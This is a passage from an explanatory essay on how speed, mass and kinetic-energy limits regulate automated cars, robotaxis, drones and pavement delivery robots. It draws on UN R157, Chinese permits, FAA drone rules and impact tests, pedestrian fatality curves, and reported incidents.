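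Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h in September 2020, before the regulation took effect. According to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2020), eleven delegations broadly supported the change. Switzerland objected that it was revising its traffic rules on the assumption of a 60 km/h limit, and Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the change. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the higher limit in June 2022, and it took effect in January 2023.

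*UN allows autonomous vehicles to drive up to 130 km/h* (Wessling, 2022) reports that the higher limit built on experience countries had gained since 2020. That experience must have been limited, because Honda had leased only about 100 Level 3 cars in Japan from March 2021, and Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany only in May 2022. If each Honda had driven itself for an hour a day, the fleet would have logged about 45,000 hours by the time of the vote, or 1.5% of the failure-free hours needed to confirm a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours.

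The change came with new technical requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the working party's last discussions covered lane changes, evasive manoeuvres, data recording and tests. The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows a system to exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes to reach a safe stopping place when the driver fails to take over. A system limited to 60 km/h may stop in its lane, which is tolerable in a traffic jam but very dangerous in fast traffic.

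Changing lanes adds a risk because the car has to detect traffic approaching from behind. In *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022), the motorcyclists' federation FEMA called for motorcycle safety to have the highest priority in these manoeuvres.

### What the higher speed demands of the sensors

A car has 4.7 times as much kinetic energy at 130 km/h as at 60 km/h. Hitting a wall at 60 km/h is like falling from 14 metres, and at 130 km/h it is like falling from 66 metres. Braking distance also grows 4.7 times, but the minimum distance ahead at which the regulation requires the car to detect obstacles grows only 3.3 times. The table compares these distances, using the regulation's assumed braking rate of 5 metres per second squared.

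| Maximum speed | Required sight ahead | Braking distance | Time to spare before braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s |
| 90 km/h | 75 m | 63 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s |

On a dry road, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared has about 1.6 seconds to spare at both 60 and 130 km/h. The smaller margin therefore matters mostly when the road is slippery, and the regulation requires the system to slow down then.

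A sensing error is still much more serious at the higher speed. Suppose the system detects a stationary car only at two thirds of the required distance, takes half a second to react, and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The vehicle stops in time if it was travelling at 60 km/h, but at 130 km/h it hits the car at about 45 km/h.

The original text required the car to avoid a pedestrian crossing in plain view at any speed up to the system's maximum, then 60 km/h. The amended text allows higher speeds but keeps that duty only up to 60 km/h. Above that, it requires only "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". Pedestrians' safety at motorway speeds therefore depends heavily on keeping them off the road, even though people sometimes get out of broken-down cars.

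### China's limits of 50 and 80 km/h

China approved its first two Level 3 cars for public roads in December 2025, each with its own speed limit. Xinhua's *China grants first Level-3 autonomous driving vehicle permits* (2025) reports that a Changan sedan may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in a single lane of congested traffic on selected roads in Chongqing. The other car, an Arcfox from BAIC, may drive itself at up to 80 km/h in Beijing, according to Tarantas News' *China greenlights Level 3 autonomous driving for Changan and BAIC EVs* (2025). The two companies were to start by running the cars through their own ride-hailing businesses.

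According to 中华网's *L3自动驾驶第二批准入试点进行中* (2026), these permits are tied to the product's defined limits, its operating data and later assessments. In October 2026 an official at the industry ministry said a second batch of pilots was under way.

In December 2026 BYD announced a permit to test Level 3 cars at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). A car at that speed has nearly six times the kinetic energy it would have at Changan's limit. BYD does not expect to sell such a system before 2028, which leaves time to collect evidence at the speed customers will use. A good record in Chongqing's traffic jams would be little evidence of how well a car drives at 120 km/h, where it has to see further and change lanes.

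China has also written a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on closed sites and on roads, and Level 3 cars must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over (Xinhua, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). The standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024 (TechNode, *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*, 2026).

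In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted global rules for automated driving in general, not just lane keeping. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must pass audits of how it manages safety, show that its system drives at least as well as a competent human, and keep reporting on the system's performance after sale. These rules rely on evidence about the controller, which is harder to check than a top speed.

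The draft regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027, because a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month. More than a fifth of the countries in the agreement would have to object to stop the regulation. FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a final validation of the technology in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

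### Drive Pilot: a system for traffic jams

A Level 3 system limited to 60 km/h is of little use on an open motorway. German law allows vehicles on the autobahn only if they are designed to go faster than 60 km/h. *ALKS*, by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes the 60 km/h version of the UN system as "primarily a traffic jam assistant".

How useful such a system is depends on the journey. Suppose a commuter drives 40 kilometres of clear motorway at 120 km/h and then 10 kilometres in a jam at 20 km/h. The system can handle only a fifth of the distance, but that fifth takes 30 of the 50 minutes. On a holiday trip with no jams, the driver could not use the system at all.

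Carscoops reported that Mercedes later raised Drive Pilot's limit to 95 km/h in Germany, while the limit in the United States stayed at 60 km/h. The increase made the system more useful because a car at 95 km/h can keep up with Europe's speed-limited trucks in the slow lane. A car at that speed also has 2.5 times the kinetic energy it has at 60 km/h. UN rules already allowed 130 km/h by then, so Mercedes was no longer waiting for a higher international limit, at least in Germany.

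In January 2026, news outlets reported that Mercedes was dropping Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class, its flagship sedan. Dnistran describes the withdrawal as temporary in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes it to rising costs, limited usability and supplier changes. The trade publication WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is now working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

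BMW made the same decision a month later. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, it had charged €6,000 for a Level 3 option limited to 60 km/h, and it gave limited customer benefit and a lack of demand as its reasons. S&P Global Mobility (2026) reports that the replacement allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h for a fraction of the price, but the driver has to keep watching the road.

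Buyers could choose a slow system that let them look away or a cheaper, faster one that did not, and manufacturers concluded that buyers preferred the faster one. This may be worse for safety, because the car is faster and relies on a driver whose attention may fade. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) raises a related concern, calling the expanding supervised systems risky. A strict limit on one kind of automation can push customers toward another kind with a looser limit, although the price difference probably mattered here too.

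### Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of death

The strongest argument for low speed on city streets is that it protects pedestrians. Safety campaigns long warned that a pedestrian hit at 40 mph (64 km/h) has an 85% chance of dying. That figure came from British crashes in the 1970s. It was too high because many people who are only bruised never appear in crash records, so the sample contained too large a share of severe injuries.

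In 2009 Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander corrected for this by weighting their sample to match national statistics. They studied 490 people aged 15 or over who were hit by cars in Germany between 1999 and 2007. They estimated the risk of death at an impact speed of v km/h as 1/(1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v)), which gives 1.5% at 30 km/h, 8% at 50 and 18% at 60.

Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found higher risks among 422 Americans hit in the 1990s. In 2019 Hussain and colleagues combined 20 studies from several countries and estimated even higher risks at most speeds.

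| Risk of death | Rosén and Sander | Tefft | Hussain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52 km/h | 37 km/h | 37 km/h |
| 50% | 77 km/h | 68 km/h | 59 km/h |
| 90% | 101 km/h | 93 km/h | 80 km/h |

The curves differ because the victims' ages, the vehicles and the corrections for missing minor injuries differ. Tefft estimated that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph is about as likely to die as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph. All three curves rise steeply between 30 and 80 km/h, so a few extra kilometres per hour add much more risk in that range than at walking pace.

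The risk to pedestrians also depends on the vehicle's shape. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed 202 pedestrian crashes and estimated that the risk of serious injury at 27 mph (43 km/h) was about 30% for a car of typical height and 62% for a typical pickup. A speed limit that is acceptable for a low robotaxi may therefore be too high for a tall one.

These are speeds at impact, so a car that brakes early can save a pedestrian just as a lower speed limit can.

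### Twenty-five miles an hour in exchange for fewer rules

Since 1998, American law has applied fewer safety rules to vehicles built to go slowly. A four-wheeled vehicle counts as a low-speed vehicle if its top speed is above 20 mph but no higher than 25 mph (40 km/h) and its loaded weight is under 3,000 pounds (1,361 kilograms). It needs lights, mirrors, seat belts and a few other items, but does not have to pass the crash tests that apply to ordinary cars. Most states keep such vehicles off roads with speed limits above 35 mph.

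The Californian company Nuro designed a driverless delivery vehicle, the R2, for this class. The R2 had no seats, so nobody would use a windscreen or mirrors, but the rules still required them. In February 2020 NHTSA exempted Nuro from those two requirements and from a rule about the rear-view camera. The exemption allowed up to 5,000 vehicles over two years and required Nuro to report on how they performed.

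The trade makes sense for a vehicle without passengers, because crash tests mainly protect the people inside, while the limits on speed and weight protect everyone else. At its maximum weight and speed, a vehicle in this class has about 85,000 joules of kinetic energy, less than a tenth of what a 2.3-tonne robotaxi has at 65 mph. The limit makes a death much less likely, but an adult pedestrian hit at 25 mph still has a risk of death of just under 4% by Rosén and Sander's formula, or somewhat above 10% by Tefft's estimate.

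The speed cap kept the vehicles off faster roads. A vehicle that cannot use a 45 mph road may have to take a long detour or be unable to reach a customer at all. In 2022 Nuro announced a successor with a top speed of 45 mph, at which it would have had more than three times the kinetic energy per kilogram of the earlier vehicle at its top speed. Nuro later put production on hold and turned to supplying its driving software for other companies' vehicles, including full-speed robotaxis. Pavement delivery robots travel much more slowly and stay off the road almost entirely.

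### Robotaxis reach the motorway

California initially set different limits for different robotaxi companies. In September 2021 it allowed Cruise, then owned by General Motors, to operate commercially without a safety driver in parts of San Francisco, but only at up to 30 mph and between 10 pm and 6 am. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, received a permit for roads with limits up to 65 mph, but had to keep a paid safety driver on board.

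A speed limit does little to protect someone who is already under a car, as Cruise's worst accident shows. In October 2023 another driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at no more than 8 mph. Pulling over is usually the safe choice, and UN Regulation 157 requires cars approved for higher speeds to be able to do it, but the software had misclassified the collision. California suspended the company's permits.

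Waymo kept its passengers off motorways for years, even where its permits allowed motorway trips. It tested motorway driving with its employees, then opened it to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. The company said this could cut journey times by up to 50%.

Using motorways could plausibly halve the time of a long trip. Twenty miles on city streets at an average of 20 mph take an hour. If 16 of those miles are on a motorway at 60 mph, the journey takes 28 minutes. A two-mile ride across town gains nothing. A car that finishes in half the time can also carry more passengers in a day, so the years on slower streets cost Waymo revenue as well as slowing riders down.

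### Do slow cars get in the way?

The objection raised against slower trucks, that they cause crashes by forcing others to pass them, applies to some of these cars more than others. A low-speed vehicle doing 25 mph on a 35 mph road takes 41 seconds longer per mile than traffic at 35 mph. If 600 vehicles an hour follow it and none can pass, about seven will be waiting behind it by the end of the mile. Because the speed difference is only 10 mph, the queue is more of a nuisance than a danger.

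A Level 3 car doing 60 km/h would be far more dangerous on a clear motorway than in congestion, because other traffic might approach it at twice its speed. Regulators and manufacturers avoided this by restricting the slow systems to congestion, where other traffic is also slow. The objection therefore supports matching a speed limit to the road much more than it supports having no limit.

Robotaxis have obstructed traffic mostly by stopping. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars halted at junctions where the traffic lights had failed, which a higher speed limit would not have prevented. The company suspended its service.

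### Low speed or better driving?

Waymo publishes the largest safety record of any robotaxi company. Over 127 million miles without a human driver, up to September 2025, it reported about 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, about 90% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault, so they would include a robotaxi being hit from behind because it was driving too slowly.

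Low speed can explain only a small part of the 80% reduction in injury crashes. The comparison is with people driving on the same kinds of city street. Waymo's cars have some advantage because they generally keep to the speed limit, while many people exceed it. But under the power model, in which injury crashes vary with the square of average speed, the robotaxis would have to drive 55% slower than everyone else to achieve an 80% reduction. If people averaged 25 mph, the robotaxis would have to average 11 mph, and few riders would pay for such a slow trip. A more realistic speed difference of 10% would reduce injury crashes by 19%.

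Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from how the cars drive. They don't drink, text or fall asleep, and they look in every direction at once. Some may come from well-maintained vehicles and from the company's choice of where and when to operate. The figures come from Waymo's own analysis, although it draws on crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. They provide little evidence about deaths specifically. About 1.3 people die in US crashes per 100 million miles driven, so even human drivers would have had only one or two fatal crashes over that distance.

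In January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. A Waymo car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo estimated from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph, with more than five times the energy. The car's low starting speed, as well as its reactions, made the impact weaker. If the car had been going 25 mph and braked equally hard over the same distance, it would have hit the child at about 19 mph.

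Motorways will be a harder test. Waymo's figures up to September 2025 come from city streets, where people often survive a mistake made at 25 mph. At 65 mph the same car has nearly seven times the kinetic energy, so it has to make far fewer serious mistakes to keep the same safety record.

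## Drones and pavement delivery robots: lighter rules for lighter machines

An American low-speed vehicle can skip most crash tests because it cannot go faster than 25 mph. Drone law also relaxes the rules for more limited machines, in several tiers. Regulators sort drones by mass, speed or the injury they could cause, and operators may fly smaller drones in more places, with less training and paperwork. Several US states have similar laws for delivery robots that share pavements with pedestrians. Most of these limits are the same whether a person or an AI system steers.

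### Europe's drone classes

The EU's lightest rules apply to the open category, which covers drones under 25 kilograms that stay below 120 metres and within the pilot's sight. Operators need no permission for these flights. Software may fly the route as long as a pilot can take over. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019) sets requirements for the class labels that manufacturers put on their drones. The label determines how close a drone may fly to people not involved in the flight.

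| Class | Mass | Top speed in level flight | Uninvolved people |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Under 250 g | 19 m/s | May fly over them, but not over crowds |
| C1 | Under 900 g, or under 80 joules transferred to a person's head | 19 m/s | Must avoid flying over them |
| C2 | Under 4 kg | No cap, but most have a 3 m/s slow mode | Must stay 30 m away, or 5 m in slow mode |
| C3 and C4 | Under 25 kg | No cap | Nobody in the area, and 150 m from built-up areas |

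The pilot of a C0 drone only has to read the manual. A C1 pilot takes an online course and a test, and a C2 pilot needs a further exam to fly near people. At 19 metres per second, a 250-gram drone has 45 joules of kinetic energy and a 25-kilogram one has 4,500.

Class C4 is an exception to the principle of lighter rules for lighter machines. It is meant for model aircraft, which can weigh nearly 25 kilograms. The Commission spared them "disproportionate technical requirements" because they already had a good level of safety. But a C4 aircraft may not have automatic flight modes except to help stabilise it or deal with a lost radio link, so an AI-flown drone of the same weight cannot use this exception.

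### American limits

The Federal Aviation Administration's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) is the basic American rule for small drones. The FAA had proposed limits of 55 pounds (25 kilograms), 100 mph and an altitude of 500 feet, according to FLYING's *Highlights Of The FAAs Proposal*. The final rule kept the weight and speed limits but lowered the ceiling to 400 feet (122 metres). A drone at the weight and speed limits has about 25,000 joules of kinetic energy, as much as a 1,500-kilogram car at 21 km/h. Partly for that reason, the rule banned flights over people unless they were taking part in the operation, under a roof or in a parked vehicle. Operators needed a waiver to go beyond these restrictions.

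The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021) replaced that ban with four categories.

| Category | What the drone must satisfy | Where it may fly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs no more than 0.55 pounds (249.5 g) | Over people |
| 2 | Injures no more than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) | Over people |
| 3 | Injures no more than a rigid object transferring 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) | Over closed sites where the operator has warned everyone, or briefly over people elsewhere, but never over crowds |
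| 4 | Has an airworthiness certificate | Wherever its flight manual allows |

Drones in Categories 1 to 3 must not have exposed blades that would cut skin. To hover over a crowd, a drone in Category 1, 2 or 4 must also broadcast its identity.

### Fifteen joules

A 250-gram drone has 15 joules of kinetic energy at 11 metres per second, or about 39 km/h. A 25-kilogram drone has the same energy at 1.1 metres per second, a slow walking pace. A legal cap of 15 joules on kinetic energy would therefore leave the small drone useful but make the large one nearly worthless.

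Falling makes the difference greater. A falling object gains energy equal to its weight times the distance it drops, so the small drone gains 15 joules in about 6 metres and the large one in 6 centimetres. A cap on flying speed has no effect once the motors stop. A 4-kilogram drone in Europe's 3 m/s slow mode has at most 18 joules of kinetic energy in flight, but it gains nearly 200 by falling 5 metres.

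Air resistance eventually limits a falling drone's speed to √(2mg/ρC_dA), where m is its mass, g is gravity, ρ is the density of air, C_d is a drag coefficient and A is the area it presents to the air. Its kinetic energy at that speed is m²g/ρC_dA, so doubling its mass without making it any bigger quadruples the most energy it can gain by falling. A limit on mass reduces harm much more for drones than for trucks, whose harm to a pedestrian depends mainly on speed.

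### How 250 grams became the threshold

The American threshold comes from a task force the FAA set up in 2015 to decide which drones should have to be registered. The task force started from an estimate that an object with 80 joules of kinetic energy has a 30% chance of killing someone it hits on the head. Using the falling-speed formula, it calculated that a 250-gram drone would land at about 25 metres per second, with roughly 80 joules.

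The task force then estimated how often such a drone would kill someone on the ground. It assumed one failure every 100 flight hours, a city with 10,000 people per square mile, a fifth of them outdoors and unprotected, and a target of 0.02 square metres per person. Multiplying these figures by the 30% gives about one death per 20 million flight hours.

The estimate depends as much on reliability as on mass. If better software and motors reduced failures to one per 1,000 hours, the estimated deaths would fall by 90%, and a heavier drone could fly at the same level of risk. But the threshold has stayed at 250 grams, so a manufacturer gets no regulatory benefit from making a drone more reliable unless it applies for an airworthiness certificate.

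The task force wanted its 0.55-pound figure used only for registration. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, and other commenters reminded the FAA of this when it proposed the same weight for flights over people. Many asked for 1 pound, and the highest suggestion was 8 pounds. The FAA kept 0.55 pounds on the advice of a second committee and its own analysis. It also rejected Boeing's suggestion to add an energy limit, because a pilot can check a drone's weight with a kitchen scale but would need a test method to check its energy.

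The limits of 11 and 25 foot-pounds come from missile and rocket ranges. The Range Commanders Council, a military body, publishes standards for the danger falling debris poses to the public, and the FAA already used similar limits for commercial space launches. This debris is mostly rigid metal, which passes nearly all its energy to whatever it hits. Drone companies objected that plastic aircraft do not behave like rocket fragments, and impact tests have largely supported this objection.

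### Drones, wood and steel

The FAA paid a group of universities called ASSURE to find out what happens when a drone hits a person. Lawrence (2017), in *Release of ASSURE's Ground Collision Severity Research*, compares a DJI Phantom 3, a piece of wood and a piece of steel, each weighing about 2.7 pounds (1.2 kilograms). All three hit a crash-test dummy at 49 to 54 feet per second (roughly 55 km/h).

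| | Phantom 3 | Wood | Steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of head injury, by car-safety standards | 0.01–0.03% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Chance of neck injury, by car-safety standards | 11–13% | 63–69% | 61–72% |
| Chance of death from a head impact, by missile-range standards | 98–99% | 99–100% | 99–100% |

The drone was slightly slower than the steel and had about 15% less energy, but that difference is too small to explain the large gap in head injuries. The drone's shell and arms bent, so much of its energy did not reach the head. The missile-range standards do not account for this and rate the drone almost as deadly as the steel.

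*UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation 2017-2019* (Arterburn, Olivares and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger round of tests, which used 16 kinds of drones and objects weighing 0.75 to 13.2 pounds. Of 33 drone impacts on four human cadavers, only one caused a fracture, a 13-centimetre crack in the forehead from a Phantom 3 at 71 feet per second (78 km/h). Car-safety formulas had given a chance of skull fracture above 85% for five of the impacts, so they too overestimate the danger from drones.

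These results are less reassuring about milder injuries. Most of the impacts were violent enough to cause a concussion by the measures used in football and car safety, but researchers can't confirm this in cadavers. In matched tests, the heads of crash-test dummies accelerated about 40% less than those of cadavers, so a manufacturer that tests only on dummies may underestimate the severity of an impact.

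Small changes in how a drone hit the head greatly changed the head's acceleration. Tilting a Phantom 3 by 9 degrees and moving it 2 inches (5 centimetres) off centre reduced the acceleration by 73%. It is therefore hard to judge from a few tests how dangerous any model is. Arterburn and colleagues think real accidents will rarely match the worst cases they tested, but nobody has worked out how rarely.

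### Why the law tests injury instead of energy

The FAA took the missile-range energies but used them to limit the severity of injury. A manufacturer has to show that its drone would cause no worse an injury than a rigid object that transfers 15 joules, so the drone itself may hit with more than 15 joules. The FAA calculates from ASSURE's data that, in one orientation, a Phantom 3 could hit a head with 176 joules before reaching the Category 2 limit, and with 298 joules before reaching the Category 3 limit.

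This difference determines whether the drone is useful. A simple cap of 15 joules would limit a Phantom 3 to 5 metres per second, and a fall from 1.3 metres would exceed the cap. A cap of 176 joules would allow a speed of 17 metres per second or a fall of about 15 metres. The drone would still need propeller guards to qualify.

Neither limit rules out a bad injury. The Phantom 3 that cracked a skull had about 270 joules of kinetic energy, less than the 298 that the FAA treats as equivalent to the Category 3 limit. Doctors class such a fracture as moderate, while the committee that advised the FAA was trying to limit serious injuries. It recommended that no more than 1% of Category 2 impacts, and 30% of Category 3 impacts, should cause a serious injury.

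European regulators asked the FAA to accept a limit of 80 joules of transferred energy, as in their own C1 class, instead of 34. The FAA refused because C1 drones must also meet requirements for structure, navigation and radio links, which make a crash less likely. This is a reasonable defence of the lower limit, but it also shows that regulators can allow more energy when they have some assurance that a drone is reliable.

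Testing is expensive, so manufacturers have looked for shortcuts. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Assessing the Safety of Small Unmanned Aircraft Impacts* (2021) offers four methods, ranging from tests on instrumented dummies to a calculation. The calculation is enough if the drone's energy on hitting the ground would be below a threshold, such as 73 joules. A 250-gram drone stays below 73 joules at speeds up to about 24 metres per second.

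### Drones of 249 grams

DJI launched the Mavic Mini in 2019 at 249 grams and advertised the figure prominently. In Japan, where aviation rules then applied to drones of 200 grams or more, it sold a 199-gram version. That version had a battery less than half as large and could fly for 18 minutes instead of 30, a 40% reduction that is hard to explain except by the law. Japan lowered its threshold to 100 grams in 2022, and the 199-gram version lost its advantage.

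DJI's Mini 4 Pro also weighs 249 grams and flies for up to 34 minutes. A larger battery extends that to 45 minutes but raises the weight to about 290 grams, too heavy for the under-250-gram category. The company's much more capable Mavic 3 launched at 895 grams, just under Europe's 900-gram limit for C1.

Designing drones to stay just under a weight threshold is not necessarily bad, since regulators presumably want people to buy lighter ones. A hobbyist who buys a 249-gram drone instead of a 900-gram one is flying something much less dangerous. But buyers who need a better camera, more wind resistance or a longer flight are worse off.

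The French drone blogger Fred (2026), in *Réglementation européenne*, reports that proposed changes to the EU rules would add requirements for drones above 100 grams. Since January 2026, Britain has required a theory test for pilots of drones weighing 100 grams or more. A lower threshold brings more pilots under the rules, but gives them less reason to choose a 249-gram drone over a heavier one.

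### Does a weight limit reward safety?

Critics argue that weight thresholds reward lightness, which is only part of what makes a drone safe, and ASSURE's tests support this. The Mavic Pro, a stiff folding drone of about 1.6 pounds (730 grams), was more likely to fracture a skull than the eBee+, a flexible fixed-wing drone of about 2.5 pounds (1.1 kilograms). A 900-gram limit with no other way to qualify would allow the Mavic Pro but not the safer eBee+.

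Design details that barely affect weight can matter as much as weight itself. Fixed-wing drones with a propeller at the front had at least three times the injury potential of those with one at the back, because the motor and a pointed hub hit first. A loose battery or camera could do more damage than a whole drone with the same energy, because these parts were dense and did not bend.

A weight limit can discourage safety equipment. The FAA's Category 1 counts everything attached to the drone toward its weight limit, which leaves a 249-gram model half a gram to spare. The model's exposed blades may cut skin, which would disqualify it, but adding propeller guards would make it too heavy for the category. The first Mavic Mini had no sensors for obstacles ahead, although DJI later fitted sensors covering every direction to a drone of the same weight.

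Category 1 has no speed limit of its own. A 249-gram racing drone with guarded blades could in principle fly over people at 100 mph, with about 250 joules of kinetic energy. Europe's 19 m/s (43 mph) cap limits a drone of that weight to 45 joules in level flight.

The FAA's injury test avoids much of this criticism because drones with soft materials and sensible shapes do better on it. But no drone qualified for Category 3 until October 2022, when the eBee X did. It was a successor to the flexible model that did well in ASSURE's tests. A weight limit is cruder, but manufacturers can meet it without a laboratory and police can check it on the spot.

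Injury tests also have gaps. ASTM's methods concentrate on the head and neck, but when several drones collided during a holiday light show in Orlando, Florida, in December 2024, one hit a seven-year-old boy in the chest, and he needed open-heart surgery. Commenters had warned the FAA that 11 foot-pounds might be too much for children and old people, and the FAA replied that the figure averages the risk across different groups. Such an average can be acceptable for the public as a whole while leaving a child much less protected than an adult.

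### Beyond the pilot's sight

Delivery drones are useful only if they can fly further than a pilot can see. In the United States, such flights still require special permission, but in August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule for them, known as Part 108. It would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (599 kilograms) including payload and flying no higher than 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). The proposal keeps the 100 mph speed limit. A drone at the weight and speed limits would have about 600,000 joules of kinetic energy, as much as a 1,500-kilogram car at just over 100 km/h.

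No design could make it safe to be hit by a machine of that size, so the proposal relies mainly on keeping heavy drones away from people. It sorts the ground into five categories by population density, from remote land to the centres of large cities. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the limits for each use. A farm drone could weigh up to 1,320 pounds but would have to stay over the emptiest land. A survey drone could weigh up to 110 pounds and a delivery drone up to 55, and both could fly over land in the middle category.

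A delivery company would need a certificate instead of a simpler permit if it used heavier drones, had more than 100 active aircraft or flew over more densely populated areas. Amazon's MK30 drone, at about 83 pounds loaded, would be too heavy for the permit. In October 2025, two MK30s flew into the same crane in Arizona within minutes. A cap on fleet size at least limits how many drones can repeat the same error.

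The FAA's *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)* (2025) outlines further Part 108 requirements for manufacturing, security, record keeping and separation from other aircraft. The separation requirements have caused the most trouble. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to a drone. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, notes exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

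The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts its position. Physics supports this position, because slowing the drone offers little protection in a mid-air collision. If a light aircraft flying at 60 metres per second hits a hovering 25-kilogram drone, the drone strikes the windscreen with 45,000 joules of kinetic energy relative to the aircraft, all of it from the aircraft's speed. The pilot may also be unable to see something so small in time to give way.

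The FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026 for finishing the rule. On 8 December the rule was still under White House review, which began on 10 July, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The industry's trade association called for immediate publication because operators had built their plans around the deadline. For now, companies have to keep applying for waivers, exemptions or certificates, and the final limits may differ from the proposed ones.

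### Pavement robots: from 50 pounds to 550

In 2017 Virginia became the first US state to allow delivery robots on pavements statewide. Starship Technologies, founded in Estonia, helped legislators draft the law, which allowed robots weighing up to 50 pounds (23 kilograms) without cargo. That limit suited Starship's own robot, which weighed about 40 pounds, but excluded larger designs. Other states soon passed similar laws with higher limits.

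The limits rose sharply around 2020, when FedEx and Amazon were developing delivery robots and lobbying state legislatures. Virginia raised its limit tenfold. The table shows the kinetic energy of an empty robot at the highest weight and pavement speed allowed.

| Law | Weight without cargo | Speed on pavements | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2017 | 50 lb (23 kg) | 10 mph | 230 J |
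| Washington State, 2019 | 120 lb (54 kg) | 6 mph | 200 J |
| North Carolina, 2020 | 500 lb (227 kg) | 10 mph | 2,270 J |
| Pennsylvania, 2020 | 550 lb (249 kg) | 12 mph | 3,590 J |
| Japan, 2023 | No limit, but at most 120 cm long and 70 cm wide | 6 km/h (3.7 mph) | 140 J for a 100 kg robot |

Washington allows more than twice the weight that Virginia originally did, but its lower speed limit more than offsets the extra weight. Japan limits only speed and size. It treats delivery robots much like electric wheelchairs, which pedestrians are already used to. It also requires an emergency stop button.

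Pennsylvania's limit allows a delivery robot nearly 16 times as much kinetic energy as Virginia's first law did. If the robot hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian who is free to move, the energy available to cause injury rises only about fivefold, from 170 joules to 830, but this smaller increase doesn't apply to someone pinned against a wall. If a robot at either limit knocks a pedestrian down, hitting the pavement may injure them more than the robot does.

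FedEx and Amazon ended their pavement robot programmes in 2022, but the higher limits remain. City transport officials had opposed heavy robots on pavements, partly because the companies would take space from pedestrians. The laws give pedestrians little in return for the extra weight. Pennsylvania lets a robot at its weight limit travel faster on the pavement than Washington allows for a robot less than a quarter as heavy.

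### Collisions and blocked kerbs

Pavement robots have injured people even at low speed. In September 2024 a Starship robot at Arizona State University reversed into an employee, who fell and hurt her back and arm. A year later, in West Hollywood, a Serve Robotics robot cut in front of a man on a mobility scooter and stopped, and the two collided. Robotaxi companies have to file crash reports, but there is no public count of accidents involving pavement robots, so nobody outside the companies that run them can calculate an injury rate.

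In Pittsburgh in 2019, a stationary Starship robot endangered Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, by blocking the ramp she needed to reach the pavement. She was crossing a four-lane road and the lights were about to change, so she had to force her way up over the kerb. The University of Pittsburgh suspended the trial, and Starship changed how its robots wait at crossings. Better software or a narrower robot could have helped her, but a lower weight or speed limit would not have.

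### What light machines can carry

Starship's current pavement robot weighs about 35 kilograms and carries about 10 kilograms at up to 6 km/h. A typical delivery drone from Wing, owned by Google's parent company, weighs 5.2 kilograms and carries 1.1 kilograms at up to about 105 km/h.

Suppose each machine carries one order per trip to a customer 3 kilometres away. The robot takes 30 minutes each way and perhaps 5 to hand over the goods, so it makes about 0.9 deliveries an hour. If the law and its design let it travel at 10 mph throughout, it could make 2.2 deliveries an hour. The drone takes under 2 minutes each way plus about 3 to climb, lower the parcel and land, so it could make 9 an hour if it never had to wait for a charged battery.

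Drones and pavement robots deliver about the same weight, 9 or 10 kilograms an hour, if they are always full. The drone is far better for a hot meal or a box of medicine, and the robot for a bag of groceries, which a drone would have to split into several loads. Neither can deliver a washing machine, as a van can. A van can also drop off dozens of parcels on one trip, so a company that replaces it with light machines needs a lot of them.

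At these speeds, the loaded drone has about 2,700 joules of kinetic energy and the loaded robot about 60. But the drone flies well above people for most of its trip, while the robot travels at leg height among pedestrians for nearly all of its journey.

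## Driverless tractors and mine trucks: small and slow, or powerful and kept apart

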